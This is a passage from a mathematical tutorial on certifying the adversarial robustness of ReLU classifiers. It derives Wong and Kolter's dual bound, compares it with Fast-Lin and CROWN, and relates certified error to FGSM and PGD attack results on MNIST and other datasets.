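Let $c$ be the vector with 1 at the true class, −1 at the rival class and 0 elsewhere, so that $c^\top \hat z_k$ is the margin when $\hat z_k$ holds the scores. The linear program is then

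$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & c^\top \hat z_k \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i && \text{for every layer } i = 1, \dots, k-1,\\
& x - \varepsilon \le z_1 \le x + \varepsilon && \text{in every coordinate},\\
& z_{i,j} = \hat z_{i,j} && \text{if } l_{i,j} \ge 0,\\
& z_{i,j} = 0 && \text{if } u_{i,j} \le 0,\\
& z_{i,j} \ge 0,\;\; z_{i,j} \ge \hat z_{i,j},\;\; (u_{i,j} - l_{i,j})\,z_{i,j} \le u_{i,j}(\hat z_{i,j} - l_{i,j}) && \text{if } l_{i,j} < 0 < u_{i,j}.
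\end{aligned}
$$

The values that the real network computes on any input in the ball satisfy all of these constraints. The program's minimum is therefore at most the true minimum margin, and if it is positive, no input in the ball makes the rival class win. The program's minimum can be zero or negative even when no such input exists, because the constraints also allow combinations of values that no input produces.

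Standard solvers can find this minimum, but the program has a variable for every activation in the network, and each pair of input and rival class needs its own program. Wong and Kolter considered this approach impractical. Computing tight pre-activation bounds would require two more programs for every hidden neuron, one for $l$ and one for $u$.

### Multipliers and the backward pass

Any feasible point of the dual gives a valid bound, so we just need to find one without a solver. As we did earlier for the small program with multipliers $p$, $q$ and $r$, we multiply each constraint by its own multiplier, add the results, and make the coefficients match.

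Let $\nu_{i+1}$ be the vector of multipliers for the equations $\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i$, with one entry per neuron. Its entries may have either sign because the constraints are equations. An unstable neuron has three more multipliers, all non-negative: $\mu$ for $z \ge 0$, $\tau$ for $z \ge \hat z$, and $\lambda$ for the upper line.

The matching starts at the output. The scores $\hat z_k$ enter the margin with coefficients $c$, so $\nu_k = c$. Substituting the last layer's equation turns the margin into

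$$c^\top \hat z_k = \nu_k^\top b_{k-1} + \hat\nu_{k-1}^\top z_{k-1}, \qquad \hat\nu_{k-1} = W_{k-1}^\top \nu_k.$$

The vector $\hat\nu_{k-1}$ holds the coefficients of the last hidden layer's outputs. In every layer, $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$ holds the coefficients of the outputs $z_i$, and $\nu_i$ those of the inputs $\hat z_i$. This fixes the sign convention: a positive $\nu$ means that a larger value at that neuron raises the bound. (Wong and Kolter state their main theorem with $\nu_k = -c$, which reverses the sign of every $\nu$. Their Algorithm 1 has the signs used here.)

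Each ReLU now needs a step from $\hat\nu$ to $\nu$. For a stable neuron that is on, $z = \hat z$ and so $\nu = \hat\nu$. For one that is off, $z = 0$ and $\nu = 0$. For an unstable neuron, matching the coefficients of $z$ and $\hat z$ gives

$$\hat\nu = \mu + \tau - (u - l)\lambda, \qquad \nu = \tau - u\lambda,$$

and with these two equations

$$\hat\nu z - \nu \hat z = \mu z + \tau (z - \hat z) + \lambda\big(u\hat z - (u-l)z\big) \;\ge\; \lambda u l.$$

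The inequality holds because the first two products cannot be negative inside the triangle, and the triangle's third inequality is $u\hat z - (u-l)z \ge ul$. Since $l$ is negative, the term $\lambda u l$ lowers the bound whenever $\lambda$ is positive.

If $\hat\nu \ge 0$, $\lambda$ can be zero, and $\hat\nu$ can be split between $\mu$ and $\tau$ in any proportion. Setting $\tau = \alpha\hat\nu$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, gives $\nu = \alpha\hat\nu$ and subtracts nothing from the dual objective. If $\hat\nu < 0$, the first equation requires $\lambda$ to be at least $|\hat\nu|/(u-l)$. Taking exactly that value and setting $\mu = \tau = 0$ gives $\nu = \frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu$ and subtracts $\frac{u|l|}{u-l}|\hat\nu|$ from the objective. A larger $\lambda$ is also feasible but would subtract more. Wong and Kolter argue that an optimal solution doesn't need a larger $\lambda$, because a point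 in the triangle cannot lie on both the upper line and a lower side, although the triangle's corners are exceptions.

| Neuron | Coefficient passed back | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on | $\nu = \hat\nu$ | 0 |
| Stable, off | $\nu = 0$ | 0 |
| Unstable, $\hat\nu \ge 0$ | $\nu = \alpha\hat\nu$, with any α in [0, 1] | 0 |
| Unstable, $\hat\nu < 0$ | $\nu = \frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu$ | $\frac{u\lvert l\rvert}{u-l}\lvert\hat\nu\rvert$ |

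Geometrically, the rules replace the ReLU with a line. If a larger neuron output would increase the margin, the worst case is a small output, so the bound uses a line below the ReLU, $\alpha\hat z$. If a larger output would reduce the margin, the worst case is a large output, so the bound uses the upper line of the triangle.

Applying the table from the last layer to the first yields a complete feasible point of the dual, whatever the choice of α. Wong and Kolter call this calculation a dual network because it has the form of a network, with the original weights transposed and a two-piece linear function in place of each unstable ReLU. It closely resembles backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients, which multiplies by 1 or 0 at each ReLU depending on whether the neuron is on at the point $x$. The dual network does the same if the neuron keeps that state throughout the ball,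 and otherwise multiplies by a number that may lie between 0 and 1. Convolutional layers need no special treatment, since a convolution is a linear map and has a transpose.

### The bound J, term by term

At the input layer, each coordinate of $z_1$ can move by ε in either direction. The smallest value of $\hat\nu_1^\top z_1$ over the ball is therefore $x^\top\hat\nu_1 - \varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$, exactly as for a linear classifier. Writing $[v]_+$ for $\max(0, v)$ and collecting everything gives the bound:

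$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;+\; x^\top \hat\nu_1 \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable } i,j} l_{i,j}\,[-\nu_{i,j}]_+ .$$

The first term sums the constants the layers add, each weighted by its coefficient in the margin. The second term is the contribution of the unperturbed input.

The third term accounts for the attacker's whole effect on the input. The vector $\hat\nu_1$ contains the slopes of a linear function that never exceeds the margin in the ball, and $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ is the most that this function can fall between the centre and a corner. FGSM uses a similar expression with the gradient at $x$ in place of $\hat\nu_1$, but the gradient gives an approximation that may be too high or too low at the far end of the ball. The result from the dual network is a proof because its linear function is always a lower bound. If every neuron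 is stable, $\hat\nu_1$ is the gradient and $J$ equals the exact minimum, $m(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$.

The last term is the sum of the neurons' contributions from the table. Each $l_{i,j}$ is negative, so the term can only lower the bound. An unstable neuron contributes only if its coefficient is negative, and it then lowers the bound by the coefficient's absolute value times the height of the triangle at $\hat z = 0$.

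Wong and Kolter set $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, the slope of the triangle's upper line, for every unstable neuron instead of searching for the best slopes. Each unstable neuron's coefficient is then multiplied by this slope, whatever the coefficient's sign.

In networks A and B, this slope is 0.625. The two hidden outputs enter the margin with coefficients $\hat\nu_2 = (1, -1)$. In network B both neurons are unstable, so $\nu_2 = (0.625, -0.625)$. Multiplying by the first layer's weights, (1, 1) for $h_1$ and (1, −1) for $h_2$, gives

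$$\hat\nu_1 = 0.625\,(1, 1) - 0.625\,(1, -1) = (0,\; 1.25).$$

In network A, $h_2$ is stable and keeps its coefficient of −1, so

$$\hat\nu_1 = 0.625\,(1, 1) - (1, -1) = (-0.375,\; 1.625).$$

With $x = (0.5, 0)$ and ε = 1, the terms of $J$ are:

| Term | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 4.1 − 2 = 2.1 | 2.1 |
| $x^\top\hat\nu_1$ | −0.1875 | 0 |
| $-\varepsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1$ | −2 | −1.25 |
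| Unstable neurons | 0 | −0.625 × 1.5 = −0.9375 |
| $J$ | −0.0875 | −0.0875 |

Both bounds are well above the −0.4 from interval arithmetic but still negative, so they certify neither network, although both networks are robust. The two totals are equal, but the unstable $h_2$ lowers the bound by 0.9375 in B, while in A no neuron lowers it and the ℓ1 term is larger.

B's figure is easy to check by hand. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ by $0.625h_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ by $0.625(h_2 + 1.5)$ gives the linear function $1.25x_2 + 1.1625$. This function equals 1.1625 at the centre, where the true margin is 2.1, and falls to −0.0875 at $x_2 = -1$.

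A smaller ball raises the bound because the ℓ1 term shrinks in proportion to ε and the pre-activation bounds move closer together, which makes the triangles smaller. At ε = 0.5, both neurons of network B range from −0.5 to 1.5 and the slope is 0.75. The bound is then 2.1 − 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.975, which is positive, so the certificate succeeds. The true minimum is 1.1. Because $l$ and $u$ also depend on ε, there is usually no simple formula for the certified radius. Weng and colleagues find it by binary search, and Wong and Kolter use Newton's method. For networks A and B, the certified radius is about 0.958, while the true radius is 1.05.

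### Pre-activation bounds by the same method

The procedure so far assumes that $l$ and $u$ are known for every hidden neuron. In a network with one hidden layer they are exact, as in A and B. In a deeper network, interval arithmetic could supply them, but its wide intervals would make nearly every neuron unstable and every triangle large.

Wong and Kolter use $J$ itself to bound the inputs to hidden neurons. This works because the derivation doesn't require $c$ to describe a margin, or the network to end at its real output. They cut the network off at a hidden layer and set $c$ to 1 for one neuron and 0 for the others, which makes $J$ a lower bound on that neuron's input. Replacing the 1 with −1 makes $-J$ an upper bound.

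The fixed slope makes this much cheaper. Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer $i$ that is always on, a 0 for each that is always off and $u/(u-l)$ for each unstable one. For a network cut off at layer $i+1$, the backward pass is then a plain matrix product,

$$\hat\nu_1 = W_1^\top D_2 W_2^\top D_3 \cdots D_i W_i^\top c,$$

and reversing the sign of $c$ just reverses the sign of every $\nu$. One calculation therefore serves for both bounds. If $\psi$ stands for the sum of the constants and $x^\top\hat\nu_1$, they are

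$$l = \psi - \varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 + \sum_{\text{unstable}} l_{i',j}\,[-\nu_{i',j}]_+, \qquad u = \psi + \varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 - \sum_{\text{unstable}} l_{i',j}\,[\nu_{i',j}]_+,$$

where the sums run over the unstable neurons of the earlier layers. Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 applies these formulas from the input towards the output:

1. Compute exact bounds for the first hidden layer from its weights and ε.
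2. Use the bounds of the latest layer to sort its neurons into always on, always off and unstable, and form its matrix $D_i$.
3. Multiply the stored matrices by $D_i W_i^\top$, which extends them by one layer.
4. Compute $l$ and $u$ for the next layer from the formulas above, and return to step 2 until every hidden layer has its bounds.

The margins then follow from the same formula for $l$, with one vector $c$ per rival class.

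If the margin of network B is the input to a neuron in a further hidden layer, that input's true range over the ball is [0.1, 4.1]. The dual formulas give $\psi = 2.1$, an ℓ1 term of 1.25 and a relaxation term of 0.9375 in each direction, hence the range [−0.0875, 4.2875]. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.4, 4.6]. The neuron is always on, but both methods treat it as unstable because their ranges include zero, so its ReLU gets a triangle that an exact calculation would not need. The triangle's height is 0.086 with the dual bounds and 0.368 with the intervals. Errors in $l$ and $u$ thus cause further errors in the layers above, and tighter bounds reduce them.

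On the random network with four hidden layers, where interval arithmetic did badly, Wong and Kolter found that the relaxed region matched the true set of outputs closely at ε = 0.05. The match became much worse as they increased ε to 0.1 and then 0.25, because more neurons became unstable. These results are weak evidence about trained networks, as Wong and Kolter warn, because the weights were random. In the MNIST network they trained for certification, few neurons were unstable in any of the three hidden layers, and about 90% of the neurons in the third layer were always off.

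Computing these bounds takes far more work than the final backward passes for the margins. One forward pass is enough for the $\psi$ terms, since $\psi$ is linear, but the ℓ1 norm is not linear and requires every entry of $\hat\nu_1$ for every neuron. Wong and Kolter get these entries by sending an identity matrix through the network, which takes one forward pass per input dimension, or 784 passes for an MNIST image. The terms for unstable neurons also need individual coefficients, so each unstable neuron requires another pass from its own layer onwards. Having fewer unstable neurons therefore reduces the computation, in addition to making the network easier to certify.

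Wong and Kolter called the method completely infeasible for large photographs. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 input dimensions, before counting any unstable neurons. They suggested random projections, among other remedies, to reduce the number of passes. Depth is less of an obstacle. The time grows as $m^2 n^3$ for a network of $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each, according to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), because bounding each layer requires matrix products back through all the layers below it. This growth is polynomial, unlike that of a search over activation patterns.

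### Fast-Lin and CROWN

Weng and colleagues arrived at the same bounds without a linear program or a dual. Their method, Fast-Lin, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,\hat z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(\hat z - l).$$

Fast-Lin starts from the output and replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the previous layer's equation and repeats both steps until only the input remains. The hand check of network B above was an example. The coefficients that appear along the way are the $\nu$ and $\hat\nu$ of the dual network.

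Weng and colleagues call their method's agreement with Algorithm 1 a coincidence and say they chose parallel lines for speed. Salman and colleagues later showed why the methods agree. Both work through the same relaxed problem one layer at a time, one from the primal side and the other from the dual. The slope of the lower line is the dual variable α.

Weng and colleagues also measured how much smaller the shortcut's certified radii are than those from a linear programming solver. The radii are averages over 100 MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen rival class, and the running times are per image on one processor core.

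| Network | Fast-Lin radius | Solver radius | Fast-Lin time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 1.12 s | 52.7 s |

Fast-Lin's radius was about 9% smaller in both cases, and it ran 133 and 47 times faster. Its gap to the true radius was larger, as measured on networks small enough for Reluplex to find the exact answer. On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the average true radius was 0.0777 and Fast-Lin certified 0.0309. With a third layer, the figures were 0.0682 and 0.0229. These networks are robust to perturbations between the certified and true radii, but Fast-Lin cannot prove it.

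CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the upper line but chooses the lower one separately for each neuron. If $u \ge |l|$ it takes α = 1, and otherwise α = 0. The aim is to make the area between the lower line and the ReLU as small as possible. The area is a triangle on each side of zero, in total

$$\frac{\alpha\, l^2 + (1-\alpha)\,u^2}{2},$$

which is smallest at one end of the range of α. With $l = -1.5$ and $u = 2.5$ it is 1.125 for α = 1, compared with 1.875 for the slope of 0.625. CROWN also accepts lines around other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

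CROWN raised the average certified radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100 (21%) on a four-layer MNIST network and from 0.00134 to 0.00169 (26%) on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. It took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin because the two bounding lines are no longer parallel, so the pass that computes a lower bound no longer gives the upper bound as well. CROWN's MNIST radius is a tenth of the ε = 0.1 that Wong and Kolter used for their trained network.

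A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound for any particular input. For networks A and B, the rule selects α = 1 for $h_1$:

| Method | α for $h_1$ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | – | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin | 0.625 | −0.0875 | −0.0875 |
| CROWN | 1 | 0.1 | −0.65 |
| True minimum margin | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |

CROWN certifies network A with a bound equal to the true minimum, but does worse than interval arithmetic on network B. The results differ because the two neurons' coefficients for $x_1$ combine differently. In A, the stable neuron $h_2$ contributes −1, which a slope of 1 for $h_1$ cancels. In B, the unstable $h_2$ contributes −0.625, so raising the slope for $h_1$ from 0.625 to 1 leaves a coefficient of 0.375 that the attacker can use. CROWN sets the slope for $h_1$ using only that neuron's $l$ and $u$, which are the same in both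 networks.

The backward pass is still in use. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe it as the core of α,β-CROWN, a GPU verifier developed from CROWN. They say one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and they recommend applying the pass recursively to compute the pre-activation bounds, as Algorithm 1 does. Their relaxation of an unstable ReLU allows any α between 0 and 1, so a program can search for slopes that suit a given network and input.

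## Turning margins into bounds on loss and error

For each rival class $j$, the dual network computes a lower bound $J_j$ on the margin $m_j$ over the whole ε-ball. If every $J_j$ is positive, the input is certified robust. The $J_j$ also give an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and training can minimise that bound to make a network easier to certify.

### A bound on the worst-case loss

Theorem 2 of Wong and Kolter feeds the negated margin bounds into the loss function as if they were the network's scores. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the result is

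$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\Delta) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-J_j}\Big).$$

The proof starts from the definition of cross-entropy. With scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and true class $y$, the loss is $\log \sum_j e^{s_j} - s_y$. Subtracting the same constant from every score leaves it unchanged, so we may subtract $s_y$. The true class then has score 0, each rival has score $s_j - s_y = -m_j$, and the loss becomes

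$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

This expression rises whenever any margin falls. Each $m_j$ is at least $J_j$ at every point of the ball, so replacing every $m_j$ with $J_j$ cannot lower the loss. The result no longer depends on the point, so it is an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball.

The proof uses only two properties of cross-entropy: adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and raising a wrong class's score never lowers the loss. Wong and Kolter note that the theorem also covers the hinge loss and the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

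Network B has one rival class, so the sum in the loss has one term. At the centre, the margin is 2.1 and the loss is 0.116. The true minimum margin of 0.1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.644. The dual bound of −0.0875 on the margin gives an upper bound of 0.738 on the worst-case loss, and the interval bound of −0.4 gives 0.913.

A loss bound below log 2, about 0.693, implies a certificate, because every term $e^{-J_j}$ must then be below 1. When there are many rivals, a certified input can still have a loss bound above log 2. For example, nine rivals with margin bounds of 1 each give a loss bound of 1.46.

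### Worst points that do not coincide

In network B, all of the excess comes from $J$ lying below the true minimum margin. With several rivals, the loss bound can be too high even if every $J_j$ is exact. Consider a linear classifier with three classes, one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and margins $m_1 = 1.5 + x$ and $m_2 = 1.5 - x$. Both margins have a minimum of 0.5, but the first reaches it at $x = -1$ and the second at $x = 1$. The theorem's bound is $\log(1 + 2e^{-0.5}) = 0.794$, because it treats both margins as if they reached their minimum at the same input. The highest loss any input produces is $\log(1 + e^{-0.5} + e^{-2.5}) = 0.524$.

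*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reduces this excess with loss fusion, which treats the loss as part of the network and bounds it directly. In the example, loss fusion replaces each exponential with the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the interval. The exponential is convex, so it lies on or below this line within the interval, and the sum of the lines is a valid upper bound. The bound now uses the worst $x$ for the sum instead of a separate worst $x$ for each rival. Here the two slopes cancel, so the sum is constant and the bound is 0.524, the true value. Loss fusion also takes less computation because it bounds one quantity instead of one per rival. Xu and colleagues report that it made certified training about a hundred times more efficient on image datasets with many classes.

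The mismatch between the rivals' worst points doesn't affect the certificate. An input is not robust if some rival wins at some point of the ball, so checking the rivals one at a time gives the same answer as checking them together. The mismatch does affect the size of the loss, and therefore training.

### Certified error and the test-time flag

To compute the certified error, one runs the dual network on every labelled test input with the true class as $y$ and counts the inputs for which some $J_j$ is zero or negative. (Wong and Kolter also accept $J_j = 0$, which allows a tie between two classes.) Inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation always count, because $J_j$ cannot exceed the margin at the unperturbed input. The calculation is valid for any ReLU network, regardless of how it was trained.

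True labels are unavailable when the network is in use, but the same calculation with the predicted class can help detect attacks. Wong and Kolter propose flagging every input that lacks a certificate for its predicted class. This catches every attack that starts from an image $x^*$ that the network classifies correctly and changes each coordinate by at most ε to produce an image $x$ that the network gets wrong. The original image $x^*$ lies in the ε-ball around $x$, and the network assigns the two images different classes, so no sound method can certify $x$.

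The alarm also flags some ordinary images, either because they lie close to a decision boundary or because the bound is too loose. On clean MNIST test images, Wong and Kolter's robustly trained network has a certified error of 5.82% and a clean error of 1.80%. The difference means that the alarm flags 4.02% of all test images even though the network classifies them correctly. With their ordinarily trained network, whose certified error is 100%, the alarm would flag every correctly classified image. An unflagged answer can also be wrong, since a certificate for the predicted class shows only that the answer is stable.

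Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that testing a ball of half the size can be enough. Suppose the network is robust at $x^*$ to perturbations of up to ε/2, and an attacker moves $x^*$ by up to ε to reach $x$. The midpoint of $x^*$ and $x$ is within ε/2 of both. If $x$ passes the test at radius ε/2, the network gives the midpoint the same answer as $x$, and by robustness it also gives the midpoint the correct answer for $x^*$. The answer at $x$ is therefore correct. The smaller ball produces fewer false alarms, but the guarantee covers only originals at which the network is robust to ε/2, while testing the full ε-ball protects every correctly classified original.

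Tramèr counts a rejected clean image as an error, so the detector's clean accuracy is only the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. If the detector tests robustness with a certificate, it may also reject images on which the network is robust but the proof fails.

His main theorem shows, in the opposite direction, that a detector robust to perturbations up to ε can be converted into a classifier robust to perturbations up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches the surrounding ε/2-ball for a point the detector accepts and returns that point's label. This search is usually intractable, so the classifier is impractical, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors whose robustness had not been proved and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Adding an option to reject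 inputs is therefore unlikely to make robustness much easier to achieve.

### The certified radius

The certified radius of an input is the largest ε at which the input still has its certificate. It is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the nearest decision boundary, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Wong and Kolter find this radius with Newton's method, which treats $J$ as a function of ε, follows its tangent to the point where it reaches zero, and repeats from there.

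For network B and ε of at least 0.25, the formulas of the dual network simplify to

$$J(\varepsilon) = 1.85 + \frac{0.0625}{\varepsilon} - 2\varepsilon.$$

At ε = 1, $J$ is −0.0875 and its slope is −2.0625. One Newton step leads to ε = 1 − 0.0875/2.0625 = 0.9576, where $J$ is about 0.0001. Because $J$ is positive there, this ε is already a certified radius, and further steps would increase it by less than 0.0001. If the search had stopped slightly above the true root, $J$ would have been negative and the final ε would not have been certified.

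On MNIST, Wong and Kolter needed five or six steps per image. For correctly classified images, the certified radius was around 0.007 after ordinary training and around 0.1 after robust training, which used a radius of 0.1. Misclassified images tended to lie nearer to a decision boundary. For the ordinary network, the real distance to the nearest adversarial example may be much larger than 0.007. PGD finds an adversarial example within 0.1 of most images, so the certificate and the attack together show only that the distance for those images is between about 0.007 and 0.1.

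### When FGSM reaches the bound

Attack and certificate meet exactly when every neuron is stable over the ball. In that case $\hat\nu_1$ is the gradient of the margin (its negative in the sign convention of Wong and Kolter's theorem), and the bound is $J = m(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$. FGSM applied to this margin moves the input to $x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla m(x))$. Because the margin is linear on the ball, its value at that point is

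$$m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\right| = m(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_1 = J.$$

The attack has found an input whose margin equals the proven minimum, so neither a stronger attack nor a tighter certificate could change the result.

Unstable neurons break this equality, and they can affect the attack and the certificate at different values of ε. Both neurons in network B are stable up to ε = 0.25.

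| ε | Margin found by FGSM | True minimum margin | Dual bound $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.0875 |

At ε = 0.5 both neurons are unstable and the dual bound is now below the true minimum, but FGSM still finds that minimum because $h_1$ only just reaches zero along the way. At ε = 1 the attack goes past the point where $h_1$ becomes inactive, and the value it finds is above the true minimum.

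*SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses the same comparison to judge how tight a certificate is, but for Euclidean balls. It compares the average lower bound over 90 problems (nine rival classes for each of ten images) with the average margin that PGD reaches. A tight bound is needed only while the PGD margin is positive, because no certificate can exist once an attack has driven the margin below zero.

The equality between FGSM and $J$ also depends on attacking one margin at a time. An attack on the cross-entropy loss follows a mixture of margins, since

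$$\nabla L = -\sum_{j \ne y} p_j \nabla m_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to rival $j$. Take the three-class linear example again with both constants lowered to 0.9, so that the margins are $0.9 + x$ and $0.9 - x$. At the centre the two rivals are equally likely and their gradients cancel. FGSM on the loss does not move at all, yet both ends of the interval are misclassified, with a margin of −0.1. FGSM on either margin finds one of them at once.

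### Attacks and certificates in 2018

Wong and Kolter compared attacks and certificates on MNIST, HAR, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each dataset they trained one network in the ordinary way and one to minimise the bound on the worst-case loss, then measured all four error figures on test data at the same ε. The image classifiers had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, followed by a layer of 100 neurons and the output layer. The HAR network had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons.

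| Dataset and training | ε | Clean error | FGSM error | PGD error | Certified error | Certified minus PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% | 18.32 |
| MNIST, robust | 0.1 | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% | 1.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 9.36% | 77.98% | 81.85% | 100% | 18.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.25% | 31.63% | 34.53% | 2.90 |
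| HAR, ordinary | 0.05 | 4.95% | 60.57% | 63.82% | 81.56% | 17.74 |
| HAR, robust | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.49% | 21.52% | 21.90% | 0.38 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.01 | 16.01% | 62.21% | 83.43% | 100% | 16.57 |
| SVHN, robust | 0.01 | 20.38% | 33.28% | 33.74% | 40.67% | 6.93 |

The last column is in percentage points. The figures above come from the table in Wong and Kolter's paper, but the paper's text gives a certified error of 42.09% and a PGD error of 34.52% for the robust SVHN network.

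On every dataset, the certified error of the robust network is far below the PGD error of the ordinary one. The robust network therefore has a lower true robust error, and no future attack within the same ball can change that. However, its clean error is higher, more than double that of the ordinary network on Fashion-MNIST.

FGSM does almost as well as PGD against the robust networks, but finds far fewer failures than PGD against the ordinary MNIST network. This is consistent with the robust networks having stable neurons, in which case one step is enough. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found that on average about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs in Wong and Kolter's MNIST network could not be shown to be stable, compared with 546 in a network of the same design trained adversarially with PGD.

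The HAR network has the narrowest interval, and Wong and Kolter found that it stayed narrow when they trained with larger ε. At ε = 0.25, the FGSM error was 64.24% and the certified error was 64.47%. At ε = 1, the clean, FGSM and certified errors were all 81.80%, as one would expect from a network that gives every input the same answer. Such a network is perfectly stable and easy to certify but useless, so judging a network requires the clean error as well as the width of the interval.

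Wong and Kolter could compare their MNIST result with only one other guarantee, a certified error of 35% that a different team had obtained at about the same time for a smaller network. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) reduced Wong and Kolter's own figure to 3.7% with a larger network and to 3.1% with a cascade of several networks. It also reported a certified error of 71% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, the corresponding errors are 1.62% on MNIST, which is lower than the clean error of the 2018 network, and 65.11% on CIFAR-10.

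### What the attack missed and what the bound lost

Inputs that are neither defeated nor certified fall into two groups. At some of them the network is not robust and the attack failed to find the bad point. At the others it is robust and the bound was too low to prove it. In terms of error,

$$\text{certified} - \text{attack} = (\text{true} - \text{attack}) + (\text{certified} - \text{true}).$$

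To tell how much of the gap is due to the attack and how much to the dual bound, we need the true robust error, which an exact solver can compute. For the robust MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues found that it was 4.38%. PGD had underestimated it by 0.27 percentage points and the dual bound had overestimated it by 1.44, so the dual bound accounted for over four fifths of the gap.

Tjeng and colleagues found that, on networks trained by Wong and Kolter's method, PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded when an adversarial example lay well inside the ball. Its success rate fell sharply when the nearest one was almost ε away, presumably because fewer starting points lead to it. They warn that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the ball, which would make it look robust to PGD. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust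 Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) gives an example from a small convolutional network. After 200 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, the network still classifies the image as an 8, but an exhaustive search finds a perturbation that changes the classification to 2.

Attacks miss some adversarial examples for numerical reasons, and Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identify three. The loss can be so close to zero that its gradient is unreliable, so they aim the attack at the second most likely class. The perturbation can switch ReLUs on or off, so that the gradient no longer applies, and they therefore replace the ReLU with a smooth function on the backward pass. The attack can also take too few steps, so they choose a starting direction in which the loss curves strongly. Correcting the first two problems on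 an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255 cut its accuracy under FGSM from 28.66% to 6.89%, and under PGD from 6.26% to 0.07%.

The corrections made less difference on networks trained for certification. For an MNIST network with ε = 0.4, they raised the PGD error from 45.04% to 45.91%, still below the true robust error of 47.60%. PGD still missed about two thirds of the vulnerable examples it had missed before, and Lee and Chandrakasan say there may be causes they did not identify.

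When computing the true error exactly would take too long, researchers still use the error under PGD in its place. *Cascading Robustness Verification* does this for two networks at ε = 0.1. Its certificates leave at most 12% of inputs possibly non-robust. PGD succeeds on 12% of inputs for one network, so the upper and lower bounds on the error agree to the nearest percentage point. For the other network, PGD succeeds on 10%, and the inputs that are neither certified nor successfully attacked may or may not be robust.

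The part of the gap due to the certificate can come from the triangle relaxation or from a poor choice of dual variables. Wong and Kolter compared their bound with the exact optimum of the linear program. The two were very close on the robustly trained MNIST network, so better slopes could have tightened the bound only slightly, and most of the looseness must come from the relaxation or from the pre-activation bounds that define it. On randomly initialised and ordinarily trained networks, the bound with the fixed slope $u/(u-l)$ fell much further short of the optimum.

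## Optimising the dual variables and the limit of the linear relaxation

Wong and Kolter fix the slope α of every unstable neuron in advance. Optimising the slopes takes some extra backward passes and can give a better bound, but no choice of slopes can raise it above the best bound the triangle relaxation can give. For many networks, that limit is far below the true minimum margin.

### One slope in networks A and B

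Each of the two small networks has a single free slope, the one for $h_1$, because $h_1$ is the only unstable neuron whose output raises the margin. In network A, replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ with $\alpha h_1$ gives the linear function

$$\alpha(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2 + 2) + 4.1 = (\alpha - 1)\,x_1 + (\alpha + 1)\,x_2 + 2.1.$$

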